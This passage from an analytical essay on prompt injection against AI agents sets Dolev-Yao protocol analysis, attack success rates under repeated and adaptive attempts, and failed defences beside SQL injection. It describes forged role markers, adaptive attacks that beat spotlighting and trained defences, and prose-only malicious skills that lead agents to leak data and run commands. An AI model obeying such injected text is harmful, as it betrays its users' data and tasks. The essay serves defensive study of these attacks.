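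As a defence, ordinary code could remove exact copies of role markers from retrieved text before it reaches the model, but Chang and colleagues found that the attack still worked when they altered the markers enough to get past a rule-based filter. Markers from one model's template also often worked on other models, including some with secret templates. The models evidently respond to text that resembles a marker, whereas a parser that accepted only exact matches would treat an altered marker as ordinary text.

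Deng and colleagues automated the search for effective forgeries. Their attacker doesn't know the target agent's template and can only query the agent. Their system generates many variants of public templates, trains a small model to represent each variant as a point in a continuous space, and searches that space for the variants most likely to work. On AgentDojo, the resulting injections succeeded 79.8 percent of the time on average across seven closed agents, including ones based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. They also examined 942 commercial agents and found more than 70 vendor-confirmed vulnerabilities, so the weakness also exists outside benchmarks, although most of those products had no confirmed flaw.

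### When the input chooses the function

In the Dolev-Yao model, an honest participant has a fixed response function $f$ for each step. When B receives a message $m$, it either sends $f(m)$ or stops because $m$ has the wrong form. The attacker can send any $m$ he can derive, but he can't change $f$. Even in the Neuman-Stubblebine attack, where Z got B to use the wrong value as a key, B was still carrying out step 4 of the protocol.

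An agent's response is closer to

$$A(m) = f_{i(m)}(m),$$

where $i(m)$ is the task that the agent pursues after reading $m$. If the page is a restaurant menu, $i(m)$ is the task Alice set, which is to summarise the page. If it is Mallory's page, $i(m)$ may be to look up the account number and email it to him. The message now determines which function the agent applies as well as the value it applies it to.

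A language model with fixed weights and fixed random choices is itself a function $F$, so we could write $A(m) = F(m)$ and treat the agent as an ordinary honest participant. But this notation doesn't necessarily help anyone predict what the agent will send. A computer that runs any program it receives also has a fixed response function, namely "run the program", yet whoever sends the program decides what the computer sends next.

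Protocol proofs work because $f$ is simple enough to write down and allows only a few kinds of reply. Nobody can write down a language model's $F$ in a form that supports such a proof. The obedience rule replaces $F$ with a crude approximation, while a runtime monitor keeps $F$ unchanged and restricts which of its outputs take effect.

### Rates and repeated attempts

A Dolev-Yao verdict ignores how often an injection succeeds, but in practice the rate matters, and so does the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

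$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$, this reaches 50 percent after 69 attempts and 87 percent after 200.

But the same 1 percent could describe a model that always follows the injection in one task out of a hundred and never in the other ninety-nine. Repeating the injection on a task would then leave the attacker's chance at 1 percent, even after 200 attempts. A success rate for single attempts can't distinguish these two models, though one is far more dangerous than the other.

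Some developers now publish success rates for repeated injection attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer's graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The success rate depends on the setting as well as the model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

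The attempts weren't independent. If they had been, with each succeeding 17.8 percent of the time, the attack would have worked at least once in 99 percent of cases by the 24th attempt. The slower rise suggests that some cases resist almost every attempt. For example, if the attack never worked in a fifth of cases and worked 22 percent of the time in the rest, it would succeed about 18 percent of the time on the first attempt and at least once in about 80 percent of cases by the 200th. Other mixtures would fit too.

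Attack success rates have since fallen in some settings. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41 percent from the same card for adaptive attacks in coding, compared with 2.09 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says Claude Sonnet 5 is more robust to injection than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark.

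These improvements help anyone who uses the models. However, if 0.41 percent is the success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts would still have a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Attackers who adapt

A measured rate also depends on who is attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve defences, some against prompt injection and others against users seeking forbidden answers. The researchers used gradient calculations, reinforcement learning and a search guided by a language model to run versions of a loop in which an attacker proposes a text, sees how the defended system responds and revises the text. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

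Several of the defences depend on separating instructions from data. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to set trusted text apart from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the untrusted text is less likely to displace it. AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the adaptive search raised the success rate from 2 to 96 percent. Against StruQ, which also relies on training, it succeeded in every case tested, usually with text that imitated a system prompt.

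Filters that look for injections did little better. The adaptive search got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and past a fourth filter 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful and didn't try to override the user, so a stricter filter would also have blocked more harmless text.

Human participants, taken together, broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 percent. This is a severe standard, because a scenario counts as broken if any one of hundreds of people breaks it. But an attacker on the open internet may also be one of many, and can copy what worked for others.

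Ji and colleagues defend testing with fixed attacks, arguing that ready-made templates are the most practical method for real attackers, who usually have little computing power and know little about the system they are attacking. This may well describe most attacks today. However, the same researchers also designed three attacks around weaknesses they had found in particular defences. One raised success rates up to fourfold and another nearly fivefold. They designed these two by studying how each defence worked, without a search that needed much computing power.

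Nobody has a definition of a model's resistance to injected instructions comparable to cryptographers' definitions of security, which can cover every attacker with a given amount of computing power.

### Degrees of attacker knowledge

Researchers have tried to replace the Dolev-Yao model's yes-or-no verdicts with degrees. *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (Moran, 2026) gives each message $M$ a value $\mu_K(M)$ between 0 and 1 that represents how far the attacker possesses it. The standard model allows only 0 or 1.

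Moran studies side channels, such as the time a computer takes to decrypt something or the power it uses. One measurement may reveal little about a key, but repeated measurements can rule out more and more candidates. The model multiplies the fractions of candidates that each observation leaves, so two observations that each leave half would together leave a quarter. Once the remaining uncertainty falls below a set threshold, the attacker counts as having the key. Some protocols that are secure in the standard model are insecure in this one, including the corrected version of Needham and Schroeder's public-key protocol.

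Moran's degrees don't describe prompt injection, because they apply to the attacker's knowledge and not to the recipient's behaviour. Moran keeps the assumption of perfect cryptography, and the honest participants still follow their protocols. Moran also distinguishes incomplete knowledge from chance events, and the success of an injection is a chance event. Mallory knows nothing about Alice's account number until the assistant sends the email, which gives him the whole number.

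Representing an injection rate would require a probabilistic obedience rule, under which the assistant follows an instruction with probability $p$. Choosing $p$ would be much harder than writing the rule, because $p$ depends on the model, the task, the wording and the attacker's effort.

### Misleading text with a correct tag

Even if training produced an assistant that never followed instructions in tool output, Mallory could still mislead it, as Louck and colleagues' product listings misled shopping agents. If Alice asks for a hotel in Lisbon, his page can falsely state that a rival hotel has closed for repairs. The assistant correctly treats this claim as data, and no type tag could help because the tag would be accurate. The tagging theorem has the same limit. Tagging stops B from using a random number as a key, but B can't tell from the tag whether a value of the right type is the right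 value.

Many injections fall between an order and a false statement. One injection that got past a filter in *The Attacker Moves Second* described a company policy that anyone who moves a calendar appointment must also delete a certain file. It reads as information about how to do the user's task properly. An injection that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's actions as steps the system required before the user's task. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't help against such injections, because the model is still trying to fulfil that request.

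Whether an agent treats text as instructions or data doesn't depend on the text's grammar. A recipe consists almost entirely of commands, and an assistant can summarise it without following them. The policy on calendar appointments could be worded as a statement of fact, and an assistant that believes it may still delete the file.

Sometimes the agent is supposed to follow the text. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, studied skills, which are folders of instructions and other files that extend what a coding agent can do. They wrote malicious skills containing only prose, which presented harmful actions as compliance rules. The agents then wrote and ran the harmful code themselves.

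Across three agent frameworks and three models, the attack leaked all the targeted data in 36 to 62 percent of runs on average and ran the attacker's commands in 31 to 64 percent. Two security scanners that had caught up to 99.8 percent of more conventional malicious skills detected none of the original versions. After Liu and colleagues refined the skills automatically, the scanners caught at most a third. These texts give directions, so they aren't purely misleading, but a tag that correctly identified them as instructions would not have stopped the agent from doing harm.

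### Why the fix for databases doesn't carry over

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a field on a website, such as the name field. If the website pastes that text into its own command, the database runs the attacker's part too. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and sends the name separately. The database then never interprets the name as a command, whatever it contains. This is much like a type tag that ordinary code always checks.

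In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns against expecting a remedy like the one for SQL injection. A programmer can enforce the difference between commands and data in a database because the database handles them differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Delimiters, training and filters are therefore attempts to add a distinction that the model itself doesn't make, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

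He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but he argues that developers should assume a language model will sometimes be confused and should limit what it can do. One rule he recommends is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While Alice's assistant read Mallory's page, it would have no more access to Alice's account number than Mallory has.

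The point about tokens shows that nothing guarantees a model will separate instructions from data, but a model could still learn to do so very reliably. The 2026 figures for coding suggest that training can make failures rare. David C's advice holds even if failures are rare, because a rare failure can still be unacceptable if the attacker can try often or the harm is severe.

### Simpler languages for agents

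If an agent will read anything, one response is to restrict what other agents can send it. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) proposes a language for messages between agents that is simple enough for a program to check completely. It is a deterministic context-free language, a class that allows messages nested inside other messages but gives every valid message exactly one structure. Two correct programs can't parse the same message differently, so an attacker can't exploit a difference between them.

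CBCL starts with eight basic message types, such as "ask", "tell" and "reply". Agents can define new types and send the definitions to each other, but a definition can't refer to itself, exceed fixed limits on size and time, or change the eight basic types. O'Connor proved in the proof-checking language Lean that the parser accepts exactly the valid messages and that CBCL stays in the same class of languages whatever definitions are added.

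A message in CBCL can therefore change how its recipient handles later messages, as an injected instruction can. But it can only add functions from a restricted set, and ordinary code checks each function before it is added. In the notation above, $i(m)$ still depends on the message, but an analyst knows every value $i(m)$ can take.

O'Connor excludes the meaning of messages, the tools behind them and the agents' actions from these guarantees. This matters because CBCL messages can contain free text. In one of O'Connor's examples, an agent uses an ordinary English sentence to tell another about a meeting. The parser can confirm that the sentence is valid text in the right place, but if the recipient passes it to a language model, the model may treat it as an instruction.

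Poll (2018), in *Strings Considered Harmful*, describes the same limit in older software. In an SQL injection, the database may parse its input correctly and do what its designers intended. The flaw is that the attacker can reach a function that was never meant for him. Checking the form of messages wouldn't fix that, and it wouldn't stop the assistant's email to Mallory, because that email is valid.

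CBCL would protect Alice's assistant better if it did not allow free text in messages. A hotel could send a price, a date and the number of available rooms, and none of these could contain an instruction. The hotel could still lie about the price. The assistant would also be unable to summarise web pages or use most of what people write about hotels, since almost all of it is in ordinary language.
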